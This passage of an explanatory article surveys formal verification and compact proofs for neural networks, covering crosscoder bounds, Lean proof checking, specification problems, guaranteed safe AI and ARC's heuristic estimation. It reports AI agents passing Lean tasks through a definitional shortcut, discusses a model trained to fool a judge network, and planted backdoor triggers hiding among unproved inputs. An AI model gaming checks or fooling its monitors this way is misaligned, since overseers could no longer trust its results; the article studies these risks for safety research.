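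The leftovers have some slight structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftovers' entries with random numbers from the same distribution, the largest shift averaged 1.31, compared with 1.85 with the real entries. But nobody has found a way to use this structure in a shorter proof, and a proof can't assume that the rest has none.

Filan asked Gross what was wrong with multiplying the matrices out, since that takes far less work than running the network on every input. Gross agreed that it isn't so bad, even for large networks, if there are only matrices to multiply. With a nonlinear step in between, a proof also has to consider all the ways that step might respond, which both agreed amounts to running the network on every input. So the difficulty is partly self-imposed in the max-of-four networks, but not in deeper ones.

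Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why noise does not build up across layers. If they are right, some true and useful bounds have no compact proof, however well anyone understands the network.

### From layer to layer

In a network with several layers, an error in one layer becomes part of the next layer's input. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses a standard inequality to track this:

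new error ≤ K × old error + δ

Here δ is the error that the explanation adds at the current layer. K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the most that the layer can stretch the distance between two sets of activations. Suppose that δ is 0.01 at every layer and that the explanation starts with no error. The limit on the error then grows like this:

| Layers | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
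| 4 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 2.55 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 40.95 |

When K = 1, the errors only add up, but when K = 2, the bound slightly more than doubles at each layer. To bring the bound back down from 40.95 to 0.12, the explanation of every layer would have to be about 340 times more accurate.

The real error may be far below this limit, because K measures how much the layer stretches errors in the direction it stretches most. Take a layer that doubles one of its hundred activations and halves the other 99. Its K is 2, but an error spread evenly over all hundred activations would shrink by nearly half. To use that shrinkage in a proof, someone would have to show that the errors never line up with the most stretched direction, at this layer or any later one.

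### Turning a crosscoder into a proof

The crosscoder study is an attempt to apply compact proofs to a language model. For each token, a crosscoder assigns a strength to every active feature on a list shared by all layers. It reconstructs each layer's activations by multiplying these same strengths by the features' directions in that layer and adding up the results.

A proof could include these strengths for every token in a dataset. Finding them requires running the model, but that computation doesn't count towards the proof's length. The verifier would then check that the strengths closely reproduce the model's input, and that each layer maps its reconstructed input close to its reconstructed output. The first check gives the starting error for the inequality above, the second gives δ for each layer, and neither depends on the task.

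However, checking a layer separately on every token would take as much work as running the model. The proof has to work out what each feature does in the layer by itself and then combine the results. This is easy for matrix multiplication, where the effect of a sum is the sum of the effects. A ReLU doesn't work this way. Suppose that one feature adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2. Separately, they give

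ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3 + 0 = 3,

but together they give ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. The features interact, and the proof has to allow for the difference.

The study handles this by choosing a dominant feature for each neuron, the one with the largest contribution to its input. It treats the dominant feature exactly and everything else as error. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error is at most the total size of the other contributions. In the example, the dominant feature predicts an output of 3, the other contribution has size 2, and the prediction is indeed off by 2. If there were instead two other contributions, 2 and −2, they would cancel and the prediction would be exactly right, but the proof would still have to allow for an error of 4, which is another case of structureless error, this time inside a single neuron.

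The study's interaction metric multiplies the size of each smaller contribution by the size of the neuron's outgoing weights. It measures how much each pair of features adds to the error in the proof.

Gross told Filan that he estimated the work would grow with the square of the number of features, because every pair might interact. He hadn't checked that this would always take less work than brute force. The main crosscoder in the study has 1,536 features, which make about 2.4 million pairs, and its training data contained 2.1 million stories of many tokens each. By this estimate, a proof would save some work over brute force, but the study's method also chooses the dominant feature separately for each token, and a compact proof would need a way to do that with less computation.

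### What the crosscoder study found

The main model has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for an average of 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, so the other 70% has to count as possible error in the proof.

The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the non-dominant contributions. This raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Raising the share to 80% increased the reconstruction error by about 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the error by about 25%. The features remained about as easy to describe as before, according to tests in which a language model wrote and checked the descriptions.

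To test how much the dominant features contribute to the model's performance, the researchers kept only one feature per neuron for each token and deleted the rest. They measured how much performance this recovered compared with deleting all of the perceptron layer's activations. In the second layer, the dominant features of a penalised crosscoder recovered 63% as much performance as its full set of features, compared with only 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

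This is a large improvement, but it is an average over tokens, and a proof needs a bound that always holds. Even with the full list of features, the share of performance recovered falls from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last, so much of the error there would remain even if the features didn't interact.

The bounds are non-vacuous within a single perceptron layer, but the researchers don't expect a useful bound for the whole model. They haven't calculated a complete one because they have no finished method for attention or layer normalisation. When the project was four weeks old, Gross told Filan that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as data points.

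The study makes some progress on attention. The score between two tokens depends on products of their features, so a verifier could calculate a number for each pair of features once and reuse it for every text. In the researchers' example, one pair interacts much more strongly than any other. If most pairs hardly matter, a proof might need to track only a few. The researchers still need to explain what attention does with the information it collects.

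Even without a complete proof, the interaction metric can show which features need to be explained together. The researchers used it to sort the features of one layer into 73 clusters. Given descriptions of a few features from a cluster, a language model picked another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This supports using the metric as a research tool, but it isn't progress towards a bound for the whole model.

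### The largest networks so far

How large a network proofs have reached depends on what they have to cover:

| Guarantee | Network | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the whole network | Group-operation networks with about 46,000 weights | Every possible input |
| Error within one perceptron layer | Story-writing model with 33 million parameters | A dataset of stories |
| Agreement between one layer and its interpretable stand-in | GPT-2 | Activations near one sentence |
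| Unchanged prediction | Residual network for small photographs | Slight changes to some pixels of one image |

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further for attention in pretrained transformers. For example, it certifies that the tokens receiving the most attention from a head stay the same under any small change to one input. This is a useful check because researchers often work out what a head does by examining single inputs. However, the guarantee covers only inputs close to the original and only one kind of mechanism.

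The larger networks in the table have guarantees for only one layer or one small region. The crosscoder researchers found a similar trade-off between interaction and reconstruction in models whose sizes span three orders of magnitude, but that result is about how well the penalty works and gives no bound for the larger models.

### Writing proofs and finding short ones

A large network may lack a compact proof because nobody has the time to write one or because no short proof exists. The crosscoder study calls the need to write proofs by hand the key bottleneck, but its results suggest that automating the writing isn't enough.

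AI has already greatly changed proof writing in mathematics. Much of this work uses Lean, a proof assistant. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that a small trusted part of Lean, called the kernel, does the final checking, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. In *A Machine-Checked Proof that Gardam's Ã₂ Lattice Does Not Have Unique Products* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the Lean code for a result in group theory. Readers don't have to trust Claude's code, because the kernel checked the theorem.

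This arrangement would suit compact proofs well because a sound verifier never certifies a false bound, so an AI system could safely propose thousands of explanations. If the AI system also wrote the argument that the verifier is sound, Lean could check that argument too.

People would still have to check what the theorem means. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents whose solutions to 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. Lean can't detect this, because it checks whether a statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, not whether the statement means what the reader thinks. An AI system could "prove" that a network is 99% accurate by defining accuracy badly. This would be easy to spot for the max-of-four networks, since the task and the network's design take only a few lines to define.

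Researchers have begun to use these tools for machine learning theory. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) includes Lean versions of two theorems about how a simplified model's error varies with its weights, and recommends doing the same for other suitable results. The theorems are general results about simplified models, so they don't bound what a particular trained network does.

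Checking proofs could also become a problem as they grow. Gross told Filan that the time a proof assistant needs can grow much faster than the size of the program it is checking, and that one example from his doctoral research would have taken over 4 million years. He blamed this almost entirely on how proof assistants work. Few engineers have tried to make them faster, so he expects large improvements to be fairly easy.

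None of this guarantees that a short proof exists. *ProofVMM* (2026) cites a joint statement on the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. The theorem is no less true because its proof is long, but a compact proof has to be much shorter than brute force, and a system that writes enormous proofs may never find a compact one.

AI could still help by finding better inequalities or patterns that people have missed. In the max-of-four network, the max row-diff trick reduced the limit on the leftovers from 2,732 to 97 without multiplying out the matrices. The remaining gap is a factor of about 50, and a cleverer method might close some of it. If no cleverer method exists, getting better at writing proofs won't help, and the network itself has to change.

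### Making networks easier to prove things about

Gross told Filan that he was advising projects to reduce noise in networks by fine-tuning them. The max-of-four networks are a promising case. He thinks replacing the attention table with its single main pattern slightly improves their performance, so training could remove the rest of the table without making them worse.

Noise is harder to deal with when it comes from parts of a network that are useful for something else, because training can't suppress those parts without hurting performance. Networks often store many features as directions in the same set of activations, and each feature interferes slightly with the others. The interference is usually small, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Proving that it is small for a particular set of directions seems to require checking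 every pair. According to Gross, finding a much faster method would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

He suggests replacing random directions with systematic ones, which computer scientists call derandomisation. For example, the dimensions could be the 961 points of a 31 by 31 grid. Each quadratic formula y = ax² + bx + c, with a, b and c whole numbers from 0 to 30 and all arithmetic done using remainders after division by 31, has a graph of 31 points. It defines a direction with the value 1/√31 at those points and zero at every other point. There are 31³ = 29,791 such directions. Two different quadratics share at most two points, so the overlap between any two directions is at most 2/31, or about 0.065, and there is no need to check the roughly 444 million pairs individually.

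Trained networks don't normally arrange their features this neatly, and it isn't clear that a large model could be trained to do so without losing performance. Gross thinks derandomisation will be necessary, but he doesn't present it as a method he has tested.

The crosscoder researchers propose a more modest change to the proof instead of the network. A verifier could treat the two or three largest features at a neuron exactly, so fewer contributions count as error. This gives a tighter bound but a longer proof. They also suggest grouping similar tokens, and training models without layer normalisation, which would leave one fewer nonlinear step to bound.

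When Filan asked whether to expect compact proofs about models like GPT-4, Gross answered that "realistically, we shouldn't". He expects proofs about a model as deployed to be little more than brute force with a few nearly identical inputs merged. He is more hopeful about high-stakes uses in which developers would accept large costs and reshape the model to fit a partial explanation of it. He sees no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up this way, but expects it to be very difficult.

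Some model designs may happen to shorten proofs. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights on each token. It has more than 600 billion parameters, but Gross estimated that a proof about it should be about as long as one for a model with 40 billion. However, the design also shortens brute-force proofs, so it doesn't by itself give an explanation any advantage over brute force.

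Training for provability also has risks. Banerjee and colleagues found that certified training made image classifiers easier to verify but also led them to ignore some useful parts of the image. A proof about a modified network also establishes nothing about the original unless someone bounds the difference between the two. This is acceptable if developers deploy the modified network, but less helpful to a researcher who wants to know how the original works.

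Gross would avoid proving things about a large model where possible. He suggested having AI extract the principles that a messy system follows and write a simpler program that is easier to verify. For most critical tasks, he would rather have a general model write ordinary code and then prove that the code is safe. Filan objected that people still fly aircraft and direct air traffic, apparently because they do it better than any program simple enough to verify. Gross conceded that some high-stakes tasks may need a complicated system. Those tasks would require proofs about the system itself, which he thought future AI might be able to provide.

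## Which behaviours can be stated precisely enough to prove?

Proving something about a network requires stating exactly which inputs the claim covers and what must be true of the output. This takes one line for the networks that find the largest of four numbers, but nobody knows how to do it for much of what people want from a language model.

### From numbers to photographs

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the usual form of a property:

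for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) satisfies a condition ψ.

For the max-of-four networks, X is the set of 16,777,216 lists, and ψ is "the highest logit belongs to the largest number in the list". Photographs are harder because nobody can write a formula for which arrays of pixels show a stop sign. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, give this as a reason why verification research has concentrated on local robustness, which avoids the problem:

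for every x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x′).

Here x is one chosen image and ε is the radius. The formula only compares the network's outputs with each other, so a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign still satisfies it if it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. To prove that the answers are also right, someone has to supply the correct label for x. The proof then applies that person's label to every image within ε of x.

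A classifier can't be required to give the same answer to every pair of nearly identical images, because it has to switch from one answer to another somewhere. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a property that lets the answer change near the boundary between two answers. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls properties that compare several runs of a network "relational". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the standard language of the field's annual competition couldn't express relational properties until a new version came out in 2026.

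Even a simple property must be stated carefully. Suppose an output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.99995. One tool proves the property, and another submits the input that produces 0.99995, claiming it is a counterexample. If the judges allow a rounding tolerance of 0.0001, both answers count as correct. Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules in 2026 because the old tolerance allowed such contradictions.

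### "Does not deceive"

There is no agreed formal statement of the claim that a language model doesn't deceive its users. Requiring every statement to be true would rule out honest mistakes, which aren't deception, and would still allow true statements that mislead. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. A better definition would probably mention what the model believes and what it is trying to make the user believe, but neither is part of the output.

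*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from the network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

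Interpretability might help by finding the activations that represent what a model takes to be true. Researchers could then define a lie as a statement that contradicts what those activations represent. But the explanation would then be part of the definition as well as the proof, and a sound proof doesn't guarantee that the definition is right. In an ordinary compact proof, a wrong explanation can only loosen the bound. If the explanation also defines "belief", a wrong one could leave us with a valid proof of a tight bound on something unrelated to belief.

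### What an average leaves out

Accuracy is easy to define, but a bound on it leaves some inputs uncovered. The cubic verifier for the max-of-four networks counts only the lists on which it can prove the network right, as the code in Topos Institute's slides shows. Its average bound of 0.9531 therefore leaves about 787,000 lists unproved. The networks' true accuracy averages 0.9992, so only about 13,000 of these are mistakes, but the proof doesn't identify them. For the networks that multiply permutations of five objects, a 95% bound leaves 720 of the 14,400 pairs unproved.

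These inputs could easily include a rare failure. Suppose someone tampered with a max-of-four network so that it answers wrongly whenever the list begins 17, 42, 5. This affects 64 lists, or 0.0004% of the total. If the verifier still returned 0.9531, the theorem would still be true, and all 64 lists would be among the 787,000. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone could plant a failure in a model so that finding it without knowing the trigger is as hard as breaking a code.

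The unproved 5% are the inputs where the verifier's shortcuts are crudest, such as near ties, rather than a random sample. An attacker who has the verifier can work out which inputs these are. An average also applies only when inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who finds one bad input can send it every time.

### The price of covering every input

A worst-case property must hold for every input. Gross told Filan that the same proof strategy can be used for claims such as that a network fails on no inputs, or on at most n, though the bounds might be much worse.

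For the max-of-four networks, the claim "right on every list" is usually false, so no method can prove it. The best alternative is to find exactly where the network fails by running it on the lists that the verifier couldn't certify. Checking the 787,000 remaining lists takes about a twentieth of the arithmetic of brute force, but still far more than the cubic proof. For lists of twenty numbers, the average bound of 88.4% leaves about 10³⁵ lists uncertified, far too many to run. Running the 720 pairs of permutations would take about a tenth of a second.

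Another option is to shrink the set of inputs. The cubic verifier already proves that the network is right on every list in a particular set, so a program could check whether a list belongs to that set and return no answer if it doesn't. The system would then never give a wrong answer, but it would give no answer for about 5% of lists, most of which the network would have got right.

Worst-case proofs are valuable because even a modest one can rule out a great deal. Gross gives the example of a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. Proving this would also prove that attackers can't run arbitrary code in the browser, since such code could print. Proving only that unwanted printing is very rare wouldn't rule out such attacks.

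Something similar might work for a language model. If we could prove that it never outputs a certain sentence, we would know that no prompt gives an attacker complete control over its output. But the model could still deceive people without using that sentence.

Local robustness is a worst-case property too, but a planted trigger that changes the image by more than the radius is outside the theorem.

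### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about consequences as well as outputs. They call their programme guaranteed safe AI, and it has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

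The world model can give a range of possible outcomes instead of an exact prediction. If an AI system controls the cooling of a machine that must stay below 60 degrees, a model showing that the temperature will stay below 50 is enough. This is an over-approximation, like the ranges that stand in for neurons in an abstract network. The same approach can handle people if the model lists everything a person might do and the verifier covers each possibility.

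If the world model might be wrong, the guarantee weakens over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A system that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000.

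They rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people want in every context. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties. Some of their near-term examples are at this level, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

In this programme, a guarantee counts even if nobody understands the AI system. The top level of its scale for verifiers requires a proof short enough for people to read, but the programme's proponents consider the level below sufficient, because a small program can check a proof that nobody understands. Explanations aren't the programme's goal, though they could help in finding a proof.

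### Critics and replies

Dickson argues that such guarantees are out of reach for most of the serious threats, because proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but this didn't prove that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Self-driving cars also use formal verification, but none comes with a proof that it won't crash.

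Dickson's hardest case is a chatbot whose answers might spread misinformation. A user could post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to anyone, so the developers don't even know whose minds to model.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly.

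Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, whereas the leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann proposes a cruder check: compare each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

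The reply is right that safety needs less than full prediction. But Ammann concedes that the check is beyond current science, and the check covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone inserts a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

Ammann also suggests running an advanced controller only while a simpler backup could still return the system to safety. The proof then has to cover only the next few steps, and nobody has to define safety for every situation. Because the guarantee depends on the world model, a monitor can check for signs that the model is wrong, although one reader commented on the post that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless.

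Ammann largely agrees with the critics about language. The post describes electrical grids and supply chains as good candidates, but safe chatbots as a poor one because formally specifying safety for natural language "seems intractable". Another commenter asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A proof about deception would have to answer similar questions.

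### A change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed until Ammann took over. It originally aimed to show that AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the programme had stopped funding specialised AI for this work because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the same abilities. According to the programme's page, ARIA later cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

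ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to problems with specifications, so they don't show that the critics are right. Still, it is usually easier to state what a firewall must do than what counts as harm.

The programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), also accepts part of the objection. As AI systems take over the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. Hatfield-Dodds had located the problem roughly there.

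### Another network as the judge

If nobody can define a harmful output, a second network could decide. Gross suggested to Filan that a proof could cover a claim of this form:

for every input x up to a certain length, J(M(x)) = "safe",

where M is the model and J is another model that judges its output. This is a precise statement, since both networks are just arithmetic. The specification language of Alberti and colleagues can already feed one network's output into another, although a proof now has to cover both networks.

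Such a proof shows that M never produces an output that J would flag. It provides no evidence that J is accurate, so the outputs could still be unsafe. If J classified every output as safe, the theorem would be true of any model.

A judge that is usually right can still be a poor specification. Suppose M could give 1,000 harmful answers and J recognises 990 of them. The proof rules out only those 990. If developers keep training M until the proof succeeds, and harmful answers help M score well on its task, training will push it towards the other ten. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this effect, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

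Gross's answer relies on his view that the exact theorem matters less when the proof is compact. People could learn from the proof whether M's outputs look safe because they are safe or because M fools J. But the parts of M that satisfy J may not be the parts that matter for safety.

It is also hard to choose which inputs the proof should cover. Filan asked how a proof about familiar data could rule out a catastrophe on some rare future input. Gross proposed enlarging the set, for example to all sequences up to a certain length, so that it includes whatever people might type. This works for a worst-case bound but not for an average-case one, because nearly all such sequences are gibberish. A model could be safe on 99.999% of them and still give a bomb recipe to everyone who asked for one in plain English.

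## Would a good estimate serve better than a proof?

A proof has to allow for the worst case, however unlikely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the first compact-proofs study, considers this standard too strict for large networks. It wants to use explanations to estimate what a network does, and accepts that an estimate can be wrong.

### The case against proof

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) starts from the problem that a proof must cover every possible interaction between parts of a network, even those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each possible interaction adds a worst-case error term, and these errors compound from layer to layer.

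To avoid assuming the worst, someone would have to prove that the errors have no harmful pattern, and proving that something has no pattern is notoriously hard. The digits of π look random, so mathematicians expect a tenth of them to be 0, but in 2024 they considered a proof out of reach. ARC gives similar examples, such as the output of some cryptographic hash functions (which scramble data) and the spread of a gas through a room.

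In each case, a simple argument gives the expected answer. If we treat the digits of π as random, a tenth of them should be 0. ARC calls this kind of explanation heuristic. It is a best guess, open to revision, based on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out.

### Assuming independence

The usual assumption is that two things are independent unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu named this the presumption of independence in 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) has a small example, the logical formula

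(x AND y) AND (y AND z),

in which each input is true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time. If the brackets were independent, both would be true 1/16 of the time. The right answer is 1/8, because they share y, so the formula only needs three inputs to be true. Once someone points this out, the estimate rises to 1/8.

A proof that used only the frequency of each bracket could show only that the answer lies between 0 (if the brackets were never true together) and 1/4 (if they always were). This range contains the right answer but isn't very informative. The estimate is much more specific, but it is wrong by a factor of two.

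The leftovers in the max-of-four networks show the same trade-off. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, treating the leftovers as random noise would underestimate their largest effect on attention by about 30%, whereas the best bound that avoided multiplying the matrices together was 23 times too high.

Interpretability researchers already reason without proof. If a neuron that detects curves gets strong input from an earlier curve detector, they conclude that it builds on the earlier one. ARC points out that to prove this, they would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal. In practice, they assume there isn't one unless somebody finds it.

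Gabriel Wu's draft *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), which is separate from the group-multiplication study, applied the approach to the max-of-four task. The estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds, which averaged 95% for the cubic proof and 70% for the best sub-cubic one.

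The comparison is not exact. Wu estimates "soft accuracy", the average probability the network gives to the right answer, so a right answer given 90% probability counts as 0.9. Wu also leaves out lists with repeated numbers, which make up about 9% of lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. More importantly, the true accuracy may be above or below an estimate, but it cannot be below a proved lower bound.

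### Counting surprise

A heuristic explanation doesn't produce a proof, so ARC needed another way to measure its quality. Its method, surprise accounting, asks how surprising the network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation. The unit is the bit. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The formula is

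total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts everything in the explanation that is true for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves each use all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, which amounts to 256 bits of surprise. A brute-force proof would have to check all 256 inputs.

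We might first notice that the final gate is an OR. That adds one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the total falls to

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also have a pattern. Each gate input in the top half is paired with one in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one input in each pair has a NOT, so the two always have opposite values and a correlation of −1. In later layers, either both inputs have a NOT or neither does.

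What happens to the correlation depends on the AND and OR gates. If two matching gates are of different types, their outputs are still opposites. If they are of the same type, the correlation disappears on average. We haven't yet noticed any pattern in the gate types, so we treat both cases as equally likely, and the correlation halves at each layer. It is −0.125 by the final gate, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. Describing the 15 pairs adds 15 bits, and the total is

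16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Since "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)", the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One of them is therefore always true, and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. The seven pairs of gates add 7 bits, and no surprise remains:

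| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The first term corresponds to the length of a proof and the second to the tightness of its bound. Both are in bits, so we can add them and rank any two explanations by the sum. The proof test can't rank two explanations when one gives a shorter proof and the other a tighter bound.

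Surprise accounting also gives credit for partial understanding. Knowing only that the final gate is an OR proves nothing about how often the circuit outputs TRUE, so a verifier would return 0%, as it did for the coset explanation of group multiplication. Under surprise accounting, the same fact removes more than half of the surprise. However, the pattern of NOT gates added 15 bits and saved barely more than 15, so a search that kept only clear improvements might have discarded that pattern and missed the full explanation.

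ARC decides whether to keep looking by comparing the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, then copied and negated it to make the bottom half, so there is probably nothing left to find. If a network has simply memorised facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation unless another explanation has a lower total.

The count depends on what we expected beforehand. The OR gate adds one bit only if an AND was equally likely. That assumption is reasonable for a random circuit, but it is harder to say what to expect of a trained network.

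### Matching random sampling

By 2025, ARC was concentrating on a more practical standard, which *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. If we estimate a network's average output by running it on N random inputs and averaging the results, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The principle is a conjecture that an algorithm given a suitable explanation of the network can be at least as accurate in about the same time, without relying on sampling. The explanation can be at most roughly as long as the list of weights.

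ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic but has no formal definition of the word. Roughly, the algorithm must not assume that a network behaves the same way on unchecked inputs as on checked ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs that the algorithm checks. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would still estimate an average of 0 for the other inputs, so it would return 100 divided by the number of possible inputs. It could return 1 only with an explanation of why the other inputs also give 1.

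This rule seems perverse when sampling gives the right answer, but ARC hopes that any algorithm that can match sampling under it must be using the network's structure, and will therefore do much better than sampling when there is a lot of structure. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, and each has a one in a million chance. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one disaster. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs in total.

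The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the average for the algorithm to copy. ARC therefore requires the algorithm to use the same explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

A sound verifier closes this loophole by checking every claim against the weights. ARC does not require its algorithm to check the explanation, because it argues that some facts have no short proof. If training tried many random networks and kept one whose average output happened to be unusually high, the explanation can state that the average is high, but can't prove it without a lot of computation. ARC instead wants a second program to build the explanation while the network trains, in about the time training takes, with a guarantee that the estimates are accurate on average over training runs. We would then have to trust the program that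 wrote the explanation, which compact proofs were designed to avoid.

### A 32-parameter network and a 432-parameter one

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases. The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time, update a few hidden neurons after each one, and output the position of the second-largest.

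The smallest of the three networks described in detail has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. It follows a simple formula in each of a few regions, so the researchers could check the regions one by one. They estimated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, using only a few operations. The total surprise was about 40 bits, of which 22 came from two pairs of coefficients that were equal to within about one part in 2,000.

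The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and their estimate was about as efficient as sampling. They believe they understand this network more or less fully, though they are less sure than with the first. They also hand-built an improved version that is right 99.99% of the time.

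They have not managed this for a network with 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. These neurons use the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, as in the two-number network at the start.

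Two of the other neurons track the maximum with one recent number left out. This helps find the second-largest number, because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. The researchers used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that was right 99% of the time.

Many interpretability researchers would count this as a success. ARC considers the explanation incomplete because it doesn't give a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many connections, and nobody has worked out how the errors in the approximate descriptions add up. Running the network on 10,000 random lists would give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, yet ARC would regard it as a major breakthrough if an estimate based on the explanation matched sampling here.

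### Wide networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that beats sampling for a large class of untrained networks. (This is a different team from the one that studied group multiplication.) The method estimates the average output of multi-layer perceptrons with random weights when inputs are drawn from a normal distribution.

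The first layer is easy because a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs is also normally distributed, so there is an exact formula for its average after a ReLU. If the sum has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, its average after the ReLU is 2/√(2π), or about 0.80. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.01.

Later layers are harder because activations are no longer normally distributed after a ReLU. The method, called cumulant propagation, passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer without ever running the network on an input. The summary starts with the activations' averages and how pairs of them vary together. Further terms, which involve three or more activations at a time, describe how the distribution differs from a normal one. More terms generally give a better estimate in wide networks but take more computation.

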